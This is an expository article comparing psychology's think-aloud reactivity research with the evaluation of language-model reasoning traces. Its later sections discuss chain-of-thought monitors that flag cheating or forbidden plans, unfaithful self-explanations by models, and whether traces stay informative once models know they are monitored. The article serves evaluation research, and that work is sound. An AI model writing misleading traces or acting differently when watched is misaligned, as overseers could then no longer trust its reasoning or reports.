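# Think-aloud reactivity research and the testing of required or monitored model reasoning

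## Thinking aloud, model reasoning and the problem of reactivity

Language models, AI systems that write text and now carry out long tasks on computers, often write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text is the model's reasoning trace, which many researchers call the chain of thought. Developers and outside evaluators read traces to find out whether a model is cheating on a task, misleading a user or preparing to do something its instructions forbid. They also need to know whether the model would have acted the same way if it had not been required to write out its reasoning, and whether it would have done so if nobody had been reading. They cannot tell either from the trace alone.

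Psychologists faced similar questions about people long before language models existed. To study how someone solves a problem, they ask the person to voice their thoughts while working on it, and the record of what the person says is called a think-aloud protocol. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot, for example, showed chess experts a position from an unfamiliar game and had them think aloud while choosing a move. Such a protocol is evidence of how experts normally think about chess only if the request to talk left their thinking mostly unchanged. Talking might make a player more careful or lead to a different move, and psychologists call such a change reactivity. They have a theory of when to expect it and experiments for detecting it. Evaluators of language models can use much of both, but not all, because a model relies on its written trace in ways that a person does not rely on speech.

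### How verbal reports lost their standing

Costall (2006), in *'Introspectionism' and the mythical origins of scientific psychology*, describes the history that most textbooks give, which the title calls mythical. In that history, psychology began as the study of the mind by introspection, people's observation of their own mental life. John B. Watson then rejected introspection as unreliable and redefined psychology as the science of behaviour, and the "cognitive revolution" later brought the mind back. The real course of events was no doubt less tidy, but the suspicion of verbal reports was real. In 1923 the behaviourist Karl Lashley allowed that introspection might make "the preliminary survey" but wanted objective measurement to follow. On that view, a person's account of their own thinking can suggest a hypothesis but can't test it.

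Ericsson and Simon (1980) pointed out in *Verbal Reports as Data* that experimenters who distrusted verbal reports still treated some verbal responses as hard data. They recorded a subject's "yes" to an instance of a concept, or the answer to a problem, but distrusted whatever the subject said along the way. They also grouped very different kinds of report together, since "introspection" had become the name for thinking aloud, for answers to questions after the task and for the self-analysis of trained observers. One result was that psychologists published little on how to collect such reports well, since there was no great need for care if the reports only supplied hunches.

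The most damaging attack on verbal reports was Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which argued that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments, choices and solutions. When asked why they did something, people may not search their memory. They may instead apply a theory about what usually causes what, and name a cause that seems plausible. Their answer is then correct only if the theory happens to fit the case.

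In one of their experiments, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and then did a word-association task. Some pairs were meant to prompt particular answers. For example, a student who had learned "ocean-moon" was expected to be more likely to answer "Tide" when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the average share of target answers doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never mentioned the pairs when asked for their reasons. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. In another study, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings, and they preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it.

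These results are less sweeping than they look. A doubling from 10 to 20 per cent means that roughly half of the students who gave a target answer after learning the pair would have given it anyway, and for them "My mother uses Tide" may well be the true explanation. Smith and Miller made the more general objection in 1978 that the evidence compares one person's report with an effect that exists only across groups. Šekrst and Geld (2026) restate this objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Nisbett and Wilson themselves conceded that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies do not show that people could never be accurate. The studies do show that people answer "why" questions fluently but badly, even a few seconds or minutes after the event.

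### A memory model of what people can report

Ericsson and Simon replied by asking how people produce verbal reports. A psychologist who records what people say needs a theory of how they come to say it, just as a physicist who weighs things needs at least a rudimentary theory of the balance. Ericsson and Simon kept their theory simple so that it would fit most accounts of human memory then in use.

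On this theory, thinking is a sequence of internal states, and a mental operation turns each state into the next. The two most important memory stores are long-term and short-term memory. Long-term memory is very large and more or less permanent, but slow to write to and search. Short-term memory is fast but holds only perhaps four familiar items at a time (Ericsson and Simon put a question mark after the four). It contains whatever the person is attending to, which Ericsson and Simon call heeded information. New items push old ones out, though some of the old information enters long-term memory first. Storing each new item there takes some eight to ten seconds, and the person may not be able to retrieve it later.

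In this theory, people verbalize what is in their short-term memory. A person who thinks aloud says some of what they are attending to as they attend to it. A person who reports afterwards can still draw on short-term memory if they report immediately. Otherwise, they must search long-term memory, where they may find nothing or may find a similar event from another occasion. Ericsson and Simon therefore distinguish concurrent reports, given during the task, from retrospective reports, given after it.

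Much of what the mind does never passes through short-term memory, so people cannot report it. Recognising a familiar face or word takes perhaps 50 to 100 milliseconds, and only the result becomes available to report. The same is true of skills that long practice has made automatic. Ericsson and Simon compare practice to compiling a computer program, which means translating it in advance into a form the machine can run directly, instead of having the machine interpret each line during the run. The compiled program runs about ten times as fast, but its intermediate steps can no longer be inspected.

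Their example is multiplying 17 by 45 in one's head. A person using the method taught in school starts with 7 times 45. Seven fives are 35, so the person carries a 3 and arrives at 315. The 1 in 17 stands for ten, which gives 450, and the sum is 765. At various moments short-term memory might hold "45", "17", "7", "times", the carried "3", "315", "plus" and "765", and the person could say any of these aloud. But the person could not say how they knew that seven fives are 35. That answer, like the sum of 3 and 4, came straight from long-term memory, with no intermediate step to attend to. According to the theory, then, verbal reports can follow thinking only down to steps of a second or two.

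Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, give some typical utterances from a similar task, multiplying 24 by 36: "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see", "seven twenty". They are the intermediate results of the school method, in the right order, with almost no grammar and no attempt to help a listener. They look like output from a small store of partial results, much as the theory predicts.

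With this theory, Ericsson and Simon could explain what had gone wrong in the 1977 studies. The experimenters had asked for information that was never in short-term memory. A shopper comparing stockings attends to the stockings and has no reason to attend to the effect of their position. In studies that compared two groups, subjects could not remember why they had acted differently from the other group, because they had never made that comparison. Experimenters also often asked too late, or included enough background in the question for subjects to work out a sensible answer without consulting memory. When people have no relevant memory to report, they infer an answer, and that inference should not be treated as a memory.

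This reply explains most of the failures and gives experimenters something to do about them. But it rests on assumptions about what the subjects had attended to, and Ericsson and Simon admit that the 1977 studies contain so little data on this that they "can only speculate". An older experiment by Norman Maier, which both sides cite, shows how hard the matter is to settle. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to reach one while holding the other, and told his subjects to tie the ends together. When they were stuck, he brushed against a cord and set it moving. Typically within about 45 seconds, they thought of tying a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third later reported the hint. Ericsson and Simon observe that those who didn't report it had described reaching the solution in a single step, while everyone who described more than one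 step did report it. This is roughly what one would expect if the hint had passed too quickly through short-term memory. Nisbett and Wilson point to another group, who had seen a useless hint before the useful one. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the useful one had played any part. The memory theory can account for these people by saying that they were inferring, but a listener could not have known that from their answers.

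### Three levels of verbalization

The theory's main use is to predict when talking will change thinking. Ericsson and Simon sort verbalizations into three levels by what a person has to do to the information they are attending to before saying it.

At Level 1 the thought is already in words, or in something that turns into words without effort, and the person just says it, as in "carry the 3." Saying it makes no further demand on short-term memory, so the person should think the same thoughts in the same order and at the same speed as in silence.

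At Level 2 the thought is in a nonverbal form, such as an image or the position of a puzzle piece, and the person has to put it into words. This takes time and a little mental capacity, so Ericsson and Simon predict slower work. They also predict a less complete record, because people tend to fall silent when the task gets demanding. They still expect people to go through the same steps in the same order and reach the same result.

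Level 3 covers requests that require a person to select, infer or explain, rather than just voice what is already in mind. One of the 1980 examples comes from studies in which drivers had to report every traffic hazard they noticed. To do this, a driver must keep judging whether each thing they see is a hazard, which ordinary driving may not require. A request for reasons goes further and can change the course of the thinking. If the person did not have a reason in mind when they made a move, they must now find one, and whatever they find enters short-term memory, where it can affect the next move. Ericsson and Simon add that the request should make little difference where the person would have produced the information anyway, a qualification that later users of the levels often drop.

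In their later writings, Ericsson and Simon describe Level 3 mainly as explanation. They contrast a person who merely voices thoughts with one who describes and explains them to somebody else. The explainer has to unpack compressed thoughts, check that the listener can follow and make corrections, and tends to adopt a more orderly method because it is easier to communicate. This often changes performance, usually for the better. These later descriptions leave out the driver who filters for hazards, although nothing in the theory requires the omission. An instruction to mention only certain kinds of thought still counts as Level 3 on the original definition, even though it requires no explanation.

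The evidence broadly supports the division between voicing thoughts and explaining them. According to Šekrst and Geld's summary, a meta-analysis of 94 studies by Fox, Ericsson and Best found no detectable average effect of undirected thinking aloud on accuracy, while requests to describe or explain were associated with changes in performance. The advice also gained some acceptance in behaviour analysis, a field that grew out of behaviourism. Austin and Delaney (1998), in *Protocol Analysis as a Tool for Behavior Analysis*, recommended talk-aloud methods but specifically cautioned against asking people to reflect on the causes of their own behaviour.

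The scheme has a weakness that matters to anyone who wants to borrow it. The level of a verbalization depends on what form the thought had and what the person was attending to, and an experimenter cannot observe either directly. Ericsson and Simon acknowledge this, saying that a change in performance can itself be a clue to what process the person was using, and they call the whole enterprise something of a bootstrap operation. But a theory used this way can accommodate many awkward results. In one study of a sliding-tile puzzle, people who thought aloud made more moves on the first few problems than people who worked in silence. The silent group had typed their moves into a computer, while the others had told theirs to an experimenter. Ericsson and Simon first say that the experiment cannot determine the cause, but a few lines later they find it reasonable to attribute the difference to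 something other than talking. They may be right, but a defender could say the same about almost any unwelcome finding unless the experimenter had fixed the level before seeing the data. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) found that thinking aloud altered accuracy on two of their four tasks, and concluded that researchers should check for reactivity by experiment and not rely on the theory to rule it out.

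### Two ways for a protocol to mislead

Reactivity occurs when the procedure used to obtain a report changes the task process or its result. Veridicality is how closely the report matches the process it describes. Russo and colleagues treat reactivity and nonveridicality as separate forms of invalidity. They divide nonveridicality into omissions, where the person leaves out thoughts they had, and fabrications, where the person reports thoughts that never occurred. They consider fabrications usually more serious, because an analyst cannot distinguish them from the rest of the record.

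Reactivity and inaccurate reporting can occur separately. Suppose someone would normally work out 17 times 45 by a shortcut, subtracting three 45s (135) from twenty 45s (900) to get 765. When an experimenter asks for an explanation of every step, this person switches to the school method because it is easier to explain, and describes it without a mistake. The report is veridical, but the procedure was reactive, and a researcher would be wrong to conclude that this person normally multiplies by the school method. In the stockings study, the shoppers gave their reasons after choosing, so the question could not have altered their choice, but their reasons left out the factor that had made the difference across the group.

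Reactivity and veridicality also call for different tests. To test reactivity, the experimenter compares accuracy and time with those in a silent control, a condition with the same task and no request to verbalize. Veridicality is much harder to test because it requires an independent record of the process. Russo and colleagues think reactivity should be tested first, because there is little point in checking a report of a process that the reporting has already changed. That seems right for a psychologist, who wants to know about the silent process. An evaluator of language models may be in a different position. If a model will always write its reasoning when people use it, the process that matters includes the writing, and a faithful record of that process is worth having whatever the model would have done in silence.

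### Reasoning traces and their readers

A language model produces text one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. For each new token, it passes all the text so far, including the tokens it has already produced, through a fixed stack of layers. Researchers found some years ago that models get more problems right if the prompt tells them to think step by step, and better performance is still the main reason models write out their reasoning, according to *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026). Developers train reasoning models to write long reasoning traces before answering, typically by rewarding correct final answers without rewarding or penalizing the content of the trace.

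*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model may need its reasoning trace. While a model computes a single token, information moves only from early layers to late ones. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it down and reads it back in as part of the text. Any long chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the trace, which serves as working memory. Short chains don't have to, so a model may be able to finish an easy task within its layers and still write out some reasoning. The paper therefore distinguishes between a necessity to think out loud and a propensity to do so.

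The comparison with people fails mainly because a model's trace serves as part of its memory. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) calls the trace at least analogous to human thinking out loud in which the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning, and on a hard task the model needs that feedback. In Ericsson and Simon's theory, speech is output from short-term memory, and a person who keeps quiet still has that memory. Switching off a model's trace removes part of its memory, which is more like taking away someone's pencil and paper than asking them to multiply in silence. An evaluator can therefore learn little about reactivity, in the psychologist's sense, from a drop in performance afterwards.

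For traces, the counterpart of veridicality is faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. Traces often fall short of this. One of the paper's examples comes from Lindsey and others at the AI company Anthropic, who traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. They found features that did addition and others that worked like a look-up table, with entries such as "something near 36 plus something near 60". When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, and did not mention the look-up. A person who carries a 3 when multiplying 17 by 45 really has a 3 in mind, whereas the model gave the textbook account of how to add.

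Barez and colleagues list this as a failure of chain-of-thought reasoning, but the researchers questioned the model after it had answered. Its reply is closer to the shoppers' reasons for choosing a pair of stockings than to a think-aloud protocol, and it casts more doubt on a model's explanations of itself than on the text it writes while working. Šekrst and Geld make the related point that Ericsson and Simon's framework does not apply directly to tools that translate a model's internal activity into English after the computation is over, because such tools do not report what something attended to during a task. A trace comes closer to being such a report, since the model writes it during the task, but it may not fully qualify, because a model has no attention or short-term memory in quite the sense the theory requires.

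A monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads a trace and flags anything suspicious so that someone can block the action or investigate. People can do the same job more slowly. Reading the trace is useful because the visible answer often leaves things out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested models on questions that came with a misleading hint, and found that a monitor that saw only the answer would miss 55.4 per cent of the cases in which the trace acknowledged the hint's influence. A monitor does not need a complete account of the computation, because a trace can omit a great deal and still reveal what the model plans to do. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether a reader can tell from the trace that the model is doing something dangerous.

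The evaluator's two questions correspond to two experimental conditions. In required reasoning, a model must write a trace before it answers. In monitored reasoning, a person or program reads the trace, whether or not the model is told. A developer can require traces that nobody reads, or read traces that a model writes unprompted. Monitoring can affect what a model writes only if some sign of it reaches the model through the prompt, earlier training or the monitor's interventions. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether traces become less useful to a monitor once models have information that they are being monitored. The two conditions are hard to separate in people, because a person thinking aloud in a laboratory is nearly always being recorded or heard by an experimenter. A tester can separate them in a model by requiring reasoning in every run and changing only the sentence in the prompt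 about who will read it.

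## Choosing the instruction: reporting thoughts or explaining them

"Say whatever comes into your mind" and "tell me why you are making each move" may both be called thinking aloud, but according to Ericsson and Simon's theory, only the second should change the course of the thinking. Psychologists have studied other possible sources of reactivity, such as the type of task and the time allowed, but the evidence is strongest for the wording of the instruction.

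### Saying thoughts as they come

By 1980 only a few experimenters had compared talking and silent subjects under otherwise identical conditions. Ericsson and Simon's first example is a 1973 experiment by Karpf. Karpf showed people slides, each with a pair of letters that varied in eight respects, including form (A or U), size, colour and the shape of the border. In each problem a single feature separated the right letters from the wrong ones, and the subject had to find out which. Everyone began with ten preliminary problems, which Karpf used to match the groups. Then 40 people thought aloud on 15 problems while 20 control subjects did the same problems without that instruction. Finally, both groups did five problems in silence, so that Karpf could look for after-effects.

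He found no reliable difference in the number of problems solved, either in the main set or in the last five, but the people who thought aloud took about 50 per cent longer. This is what the theory predicts for Level 2 verbalization, since people probably take in such slides as pictures but can easily put the features into words. With groups of 40 and 20, however, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, so it could have missed a modest gain or loss.

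Mental arithmetic is closer to Level 1, because the intermediate results are already in words. Dansereau and Gregg had one person multiply numbers mentally while saying every step, and the experimenter urged the person on after any long silence. They found no reliable difference in speed between talking and working silently, though one subject doesn't prove much. Dansereau later reported that two of his faster subjects, with practice, began to say only the problem and the intermediate results. They said that verbalizing everything interfered with retrieving information. An experimenter who insists on hearing everything may therefore cause interference that a looser request would avoid.

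### Giving a reason for every move

In 1962, Robert Gagné and Ernest Smith used the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to compare instructions. The player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 3 for two disks, 31 for five and 63 for six. The subjects trained on puzzles with two to five disks and then tried one with six. During training, some had to state a reason for each move, some had to look for a general principle behind the puzzles, some had to do both and some neither.

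The subjects who gave reasons solved the training puzzles in fewer moves. They also did much better on the six-disk puzzle, in both moves and time. The instruction to look for a principle made no difference there, which is a little surprising, since one would expect a general principle to carry over to a larger puzzle. Gagné and Smith suggested that having to state reasons had forced people to think. But their design couldn't rule out that speaking itself helped, or that the subjects learned more because they spent longer on each move. The experimenters believed these subjects did take longer, but nobody formally recorded the times.

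Wilder and Harvey tested both explanations in 1971. They had one group give reasons aloud, firmly instructed a second to state its reasons silently, and gave a control group neither instruction. The first two groups needed fewer moves than the control group and did not differ from each other. All three groups took about the same time, in training and on the final puzzle, so extra learning time cannot explain the advantage. Nobody could check directly that the silent group was producing reasons, but if those subjects had ignored the instruction, they should have needed about as many moves as the control group.

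The results suggest that generating reasons changes performance and that speaking them adds little. Silence alone is therefore not enough for a control condition. An instruction to consider the reason for each move has the same effect on the number of moves whether people work silently or explain aloud.

It is less clear that giving reasons made people better at the puzzle. Wilder and Harvey's subjects made fewer moves in the same time. Ericsson and Simon point out that people in such studies may try out in their heads moves they would otherwise have made by hand. In a task with switches, Duncan found that explicitly telling people to think reduced their visible attempts but made them take longer to reach a solution. Gagné and Smith's subjects were also faster on the final puzzle, which would be a real gain, but Wilder and Harvey did not find this.

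A third study, by Davis and colleagues in 1968, is harder to interpret. They asked subjects for reasons only once, at the start, and varied whether the experimenter was present. The request had no effect on a five-disk training puzzle, but the subjects who had received it later needed fewer moves on a six-disk puzzle, where nobody had to verbalize. Ericsson and Simon think that people under a heavy mental load may disregard an instruction unless someone monitors them. That would explain the training result but not the later improvement, because subjects who had ignored the instruction should have gained nothing from it. Davis and colleagues provided no analysis of what the subjects said, so nobody can tell how far they complied.

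Asking people for reasons can also make them perform worse. *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints* (Hertzum and Holmegaard, 2013) describes a study by Dickson and colleagues in which people fought a simulated forest fire. Those who gave reasons for their actions did worse than those who did not verbalize, while those who only thought aloud fell in between and did not differ reliably from either group. Hertzum and Holmegaard also cite Wilson and Schooler for a possible mechanism, which is that people who must give reasons may look for the option with the best reasons behind it instead of the best option. In other work that Ericsson and Simon cite, students understood and recalled a text better when an experimenter prompted them to explain it to themselves. A tester can expect a request for reasons to change the process, but not necessarily to improve it.

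### Ninety-four studies

Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested the prediction on a much larger scale in a 2011 meta-analysis published in *Psychological Bulletin*. They combined the results of 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants in total, into an average effect. Each study compared people who verbalized during a task with a matching group who did not.

Fox and colleagues reported the effects as correlations (*r*) between performance and the condition a person was in. An *r* of 1 or −1 would mean that the condition completely determined performance, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. A negative value means that the people who talked did worse. The average for thinking aloud was −.03, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in performance associated with the condition, here less than a tenth of one per cent. If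 half of all participants reach some standard, an *r* of −.03 means that about 48.5 per cent of those who think aloud reach it, compared with 51.5 per cent of those who work silently.

Participants who had to describe or explain their thoughts and actions performed better on average than silent ones. All the procedures tended to slow people down. This is close to what the theory predicts, and it rests on far more evidence than the three puzzle studies.

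The direction of the effect of explaining is well established, but its size is less certain. According to Hertzum and Holmegaard, 47 of the studies, with 1,995 participants, tested thinking aloud, and 27, with 875 participants, tested verbalization that included explanation. The other 20 presumably asked for descriptions or other particular content. Hertzum and Holmegaard report that in the 27 studies the condition accounted for an average of 24 per cent of the variation in performance. That would mean an *r* of about .49, which is remarkably large for a change of instruction. However, they are reporting someone else's result, and it is easy to confuse a correlation with a share of variation. If .24 were the correlation itself, the share would be just under 6 per cent. The larger figure is therefore not a sound basis for choosing a sample size.

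Fox and colleagues also looked for moderators, features of the studies that might make the effect larger or smaller. Thinking aloud remained nonreactive when they controlled statistically for whether the task was mainly visual. Time limits also made no difference in a comparison of 12 studies that had them with 35 that did not. They inferred that the limits had been long enough, since a tight limit could turn a slowdown into a lower score.

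An average near zero can hide real effects, because gains in one group can cancel losses in another, or a large effect in a small group can be diluted by many people who show none. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, cite a study in which Fox and Charness had people think aloud, without asking for explanations, while doing Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test that involves completing visual patterns. Older participants gained the equivalent of 11 IQ points on average, while younger ones gained nothing. Thinking aloud had no effect on three other tasks, including mental multiplication. Fox and Charness suspected that talking helped older people ignore irrelevant information, but their test of this idea did not support it.

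Hertzum and Holmegaard's own experiment shows how an overall result could mask an effect within a single task. Thirty-two people, half of them thinking aloud, tried to break four-digit codes in at most eight guesses. For half the codes, each guess had a 25-second limit. On most codes, a small second task interrupted them every 15 to 25 seconds, signalled by a sound, a white square on the screen or both. Thinking aloud made no reliable difference to the overall share of codes solved, with or without the time limit. But when only the white square signalled the interruptions, those thinking aloud solved 63 per cent of the codes, against 39 per cent for the others. When there was a sound, with or without the square, the two groups did about equally well.

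This result seems too weak to build much on. Each group had only 16 people, the experimenters tested many outcomes, and their explanations for the pattern fit only some of the results. The result is a reason to repeat the experiment with interruptions and to look at subgroups, but it is hardly evidence that white squares make thinking aloud useful.

### A rating is also a request

People say far less when they rate their confidence than when they explain their reasoning, but asking for the rating can still be reactive. Double and Birney review experiments on two common ratings. In a confidence rating, a person says how sure they are of an answer. In a judgment of learning, they estimate how likely they are to remember something they have just studied, usually a pair of words. Both measure metacognition, a person's knowledge and control of their own thinking, and researchers often collect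 them during a task as if asking for them had no effect on it.

In one of Double and Birney's experiments, students who rated their confidence after each item of Raven's matrices did better than students who gave no ratings, and took no longer. When Double and Birney repeated the experiment with older adults, giving ratings improved the performance of people who were confident in their reasoning and worsened the performance of people who were not, even after allowing for differences in reasoning ability. A sample with the right mix of confident and unconfident people could therefore have shown no average effect.

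Double and Birney then tested whether the effect came from judging one's answers or from the wording. They had some participants rate their confidence about something irrelevant to the test, whether two squares were the same colour. The effect remained, and it still depended on how confident people were in general. It disappeared when the irrelevant rating did not include the word "confident", and in a second experiment it weakened when they replaced "confident" with "likely". They suggest that the word draws people's attention to what they already believe about their own abilities. This is some of the most direct evidence that wording matters, because very little else changed.

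Other researchers have found no effect of confidence ratings, for instance on general-knowledge questions, and Double and Birney think that tests of abstract reasoning may be especially sensitive. The evidence on judgments of learning is also mixed. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Double and others found that making the judgments immediately after study slightly improved recall of related word pairs and had no effect on unrelated ones, though the studies were few and their results varied widely. Mitchum and colleagues found that people who made the judgments recalled fewer unrelated pairs, but only when the list also contained related pairs and people could set their own pace. They concluded that the judgments had led people to put their effort into the easier pairs. An earlier meta-analysis, by Rhodes and Tauber, compared delayed judgments with immediate ones and found a very small advantage for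 the delayed ones, 0.08 standard deviations. Because everyone in that comparison made judgments, it does not show how either kind compares with making none.

These results fit Ericsson and Simon's original definition of Level 3. People who would not otherwise have assessed their confidence must now do so, and that assessment becomes part of what they attend to. A tester who adds a rating to a think-aloud task therefore needs a separate condition for the rating, because any difference from the silent control could otherwise be due to the rating rather than to thinking aloud.

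### Writing and giving the instruction

Ericsson and Simon recommend an instruction that keeps participants' attention on the task. The experimenter tells them to concentrate on the problem and merely voice their thoughts, without describing or explaining them to anyone. The instruction can be very short. Kammerer and Gerjets (2013), in *The role of thinking-aloud instructions and prior domain knowledge in information processing*, told one group to "verbalize everything that comes to your mind" while searching the web.

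Participants need practice as well as a good instruction, because people, especially students, are used to explaining themselves. Ericsson and Simon therefore have them practise on simple problems, such as 24 times 36. For practice, Hertzum and Holmegaard had participants multiply 11 by 12, work out how many windows a friend's home has, name 20 animals, and take a pen apart and put it back together. The multiplication involves thoughts that are already in words, while counting the windows requires most people to describe a mental image. The pen exercise gives them practice in talking while their hands are busy, when it is tempting to narrate for the listener. The experimenter can hear during practice whether someone has slipped into explaining, and correct it before the real task begins.

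Once the task has started, the experimenter speaks only to say "keep talking" when the person has fallen silent. Researchers differ on how long to wait. Hertzum and Holmegaard waited 30 seconds, while Kammerer and Gerjets waited only five. With a long wait, the researcher loses some of the record. But people tend to fall silent when the task is hardest, so an early reminder may interrupt them when they most need to concentrate.

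The experimenter should avoid leading questions. In Ericsson and Simon's example, an experimenter wants to know whether someone solved a problem by first aiming at an intermediate goal, X. If the experimenter asks "Did you use X as a subgoal?", a yes is weak evidence, because the person could say yes without remembering anything. An unprompted mention of X is stronger evidence. The person may also take the question as a hint that X matters, and may approach the next problem differently to have an answer ready.

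Any remarks about speed should go to every group. Many experimenters told their subjects to take their time and concentrate on doing well, and this advice can itself change the balance between speed and quality. If only the think-aloud group hears it, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of thinking aloud.

### How usability testers depart from it

People who test websites and other products use thinking aloud more freely. Fan, Shi and Truong surveyed 197 practitioners for *Practices and Challenges of Using Think-Aloud Protocols in Industry* (2020), and 169 of them used the method. Of those who did, 61 per cent almost never ran a practice session, and 78 per cent prompted participants with questions during the test. Only 7 per cent asked participants to report just the thoughts that came naturally. Four in five asked them to voice their feelings, and a third asked for recommendations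 about the design.

Practitioners may have good reasons for requesting additional content. Hertzum (2024), in *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests*, points out that evaluators want to know why a person got stuck and how they felt about it, and the strict procedure excludes much of that information. Strict thinking aloud is also hard to achieve because participants know that the evaluator is assessing a product, and they volunteer explanations and suggestions. This extra content becomes a problem when the evaluator also measures performance. In the survey, 88 of the 169 practitioners used think-aloud tests partly or wholly for that purpose, and 157 asked for additional content, so at least 76 did both, though perhaps not in the same session.

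In *Scrutinising usability evaluation*, Hertzum, Hansen and Andersen (2009) compared strict and relaxed thinking aloud with silence. Under the strict procedure, people took longer but otherwise behaved much as they did in silence. Under the relaxed one, they also took longer, looked around the screen more, navigated more within and between pages, and reported a higher mental workload. The contrast supports the theory. But with only eight participants, the experiment could reveal large effects of the relaxed procedure without ruling out moderate effects of the strict one.

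Kammerer and Gerjets studied 44 students and got less clear-cut results. The students spent 20 minutes searching for information on two kinds of diet to advise an imaginary friend. One group received the neutral instruction and another worked silently. The experimenters told a third group to "mention the evaluation criteria you apply to select search results" and to judge web pages, and reminded them of the criteria whenever they stopped talking. Students in this third group who knew at least a moderate amount about nutrition commented more often on the quality of the information and the layout of the pages. Those who knew little did not, perhaps because they had no attention to spare.

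The comments alone cannot show that the prompt changed how students evaluated pages, since the neutral group may have made the same judgments without mentioning them. Eye movements are better evidence because the experimenters recorded them in all three groups. The prompted group, who had to state their criteria, read down the lists of search results in a less orderly sequence than the silent group. The neutral group did not differ to a statistically reliable degree from either the silent group (*p* = .08) or the prompted group (*p* = .89), so on this measure the experiment does not show that neutral wording left people's behaviour unchanged.

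Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for reasons after the task, when giving them can no longer affect performance. Hertzum's meta-analysis of 29 studies compared this retrospective procedure with concurrent thinking aloud. People who reported afterwards gave more explanations and design recommendations and spent less time on the task, although the whole session took longer. However, they may invent some of their reasons, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did.

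### Instructions for a model

The evidence on wording comes entirely from people, so an evaluator can't use the near-zero average for thinking aloud to predict how much a model will change when it writes a reasoning trace. The distinction between requests is still useful in writing prompts. "Work through the problem in writing, then answer" asks for reasoning without specifying its content. "Justify each step" asks for reasons that the model might not otherwise have produced, and "say whether any step breaks the rules" also reveals what the tester is interested in. If a model behaves better under the last prompt than with no request for reasoning, the improvement may come from the mention of rules. To find out, the tester could mention the rules in the same way in a prompt that asks for no written reasoning, much as Wilder and Harvey asked for reasons without speech.

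Practice is harder to carry over to models. People warm up to learn a way of talking, but a model given sample traces in its prompt may copy the solution method as well as the style. The samples would then be another difference between the conditions. It is safer to leave them out and read some of the resulting traces to see whether the model is working on the problem or explaining itself to a reader.

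When an evaluator asks an agent halfway through a task why it ran a particular command, the question and answer become part of the text the model reads before its next action, so they can influence what it does. The evaluator can avoid this by saving a copy of the conversation at that point, asking the question in the copy, and letting the original run continue without it. Psychologists cannot do this with human participants. The model's answer may still be invented, but the question cannot affect the original run.

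## Matching kinds of model reasoning to the levels of verbalization

Ericsson and Simon's levels classify speech by what a person has to do to a thought before saying it, which assumes that the thought comes first. In the cases that mattered most to them, the talk was "passively dependent" on the task, meaning that it expressed the person's thinking without affecting it. But everything a language model writes becomes input to what it writes next. Before applying a prediction from the human research to a model, a tester needs to know what the model is prompted to write and how it then uses that text.

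### Writing a carry and reading it back

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe a model as a single function, *M*, that runs over and over. It starts with the user's input, *S*₀. At each step it takes in the whole text so far, *S*ₖ, and produces one token, which joins the end of the text:

*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ)

The symbol ⊕ means putting one piece of text after another. Only the text passes from one step to the next. In practice, systems store some internal results to save time, but the model could recompute all of them from the tokens, so they add no information. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person whose memory goes blank every ten seconds, in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word. To solve anything long, they have to write intermediate results on the board to use later.

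Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, to write out multiplications digit by digit, and then altered its working. One example was 8,493 times 7, which is 59,451. The first step is 7 times 3, which is 21, so the last digit is 1 and the 2 is carried. The next step is 7 times 9, which is 63, and adding the carried 2 makes 65, so the tens digit is 5. When they changed the carried 2 to a 4 and let the model continue, it answered 59,471, which is the result of adding 4 to the 63 instead of 2. The original numbers were still in the text, so the model could have worked out the carry again, but it used the altered one.

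An experimenter could not change a person's answer by editing a recording of them thinking aloud. Changing "carry the 2" to "carry the 4" on the recording would not affect the answer, because the person is working from the 2 in memory. Changing the number would affect the answer of someone who was doing the sum on paper and relying on what they had written.

When Zhu and colleagues trained the model to give answers directly, its accuracy began to fall at three-digit by three-digit problems, and it failed completely on larger ones. With written working, it was almost always right. Its accuracy was slightly higher when it was trained on working that contained only numbers and symbols, without the surrounding words. This shortened working looks rather like the fragments people utter during mental arithmetic, but the model was using it to calculate.

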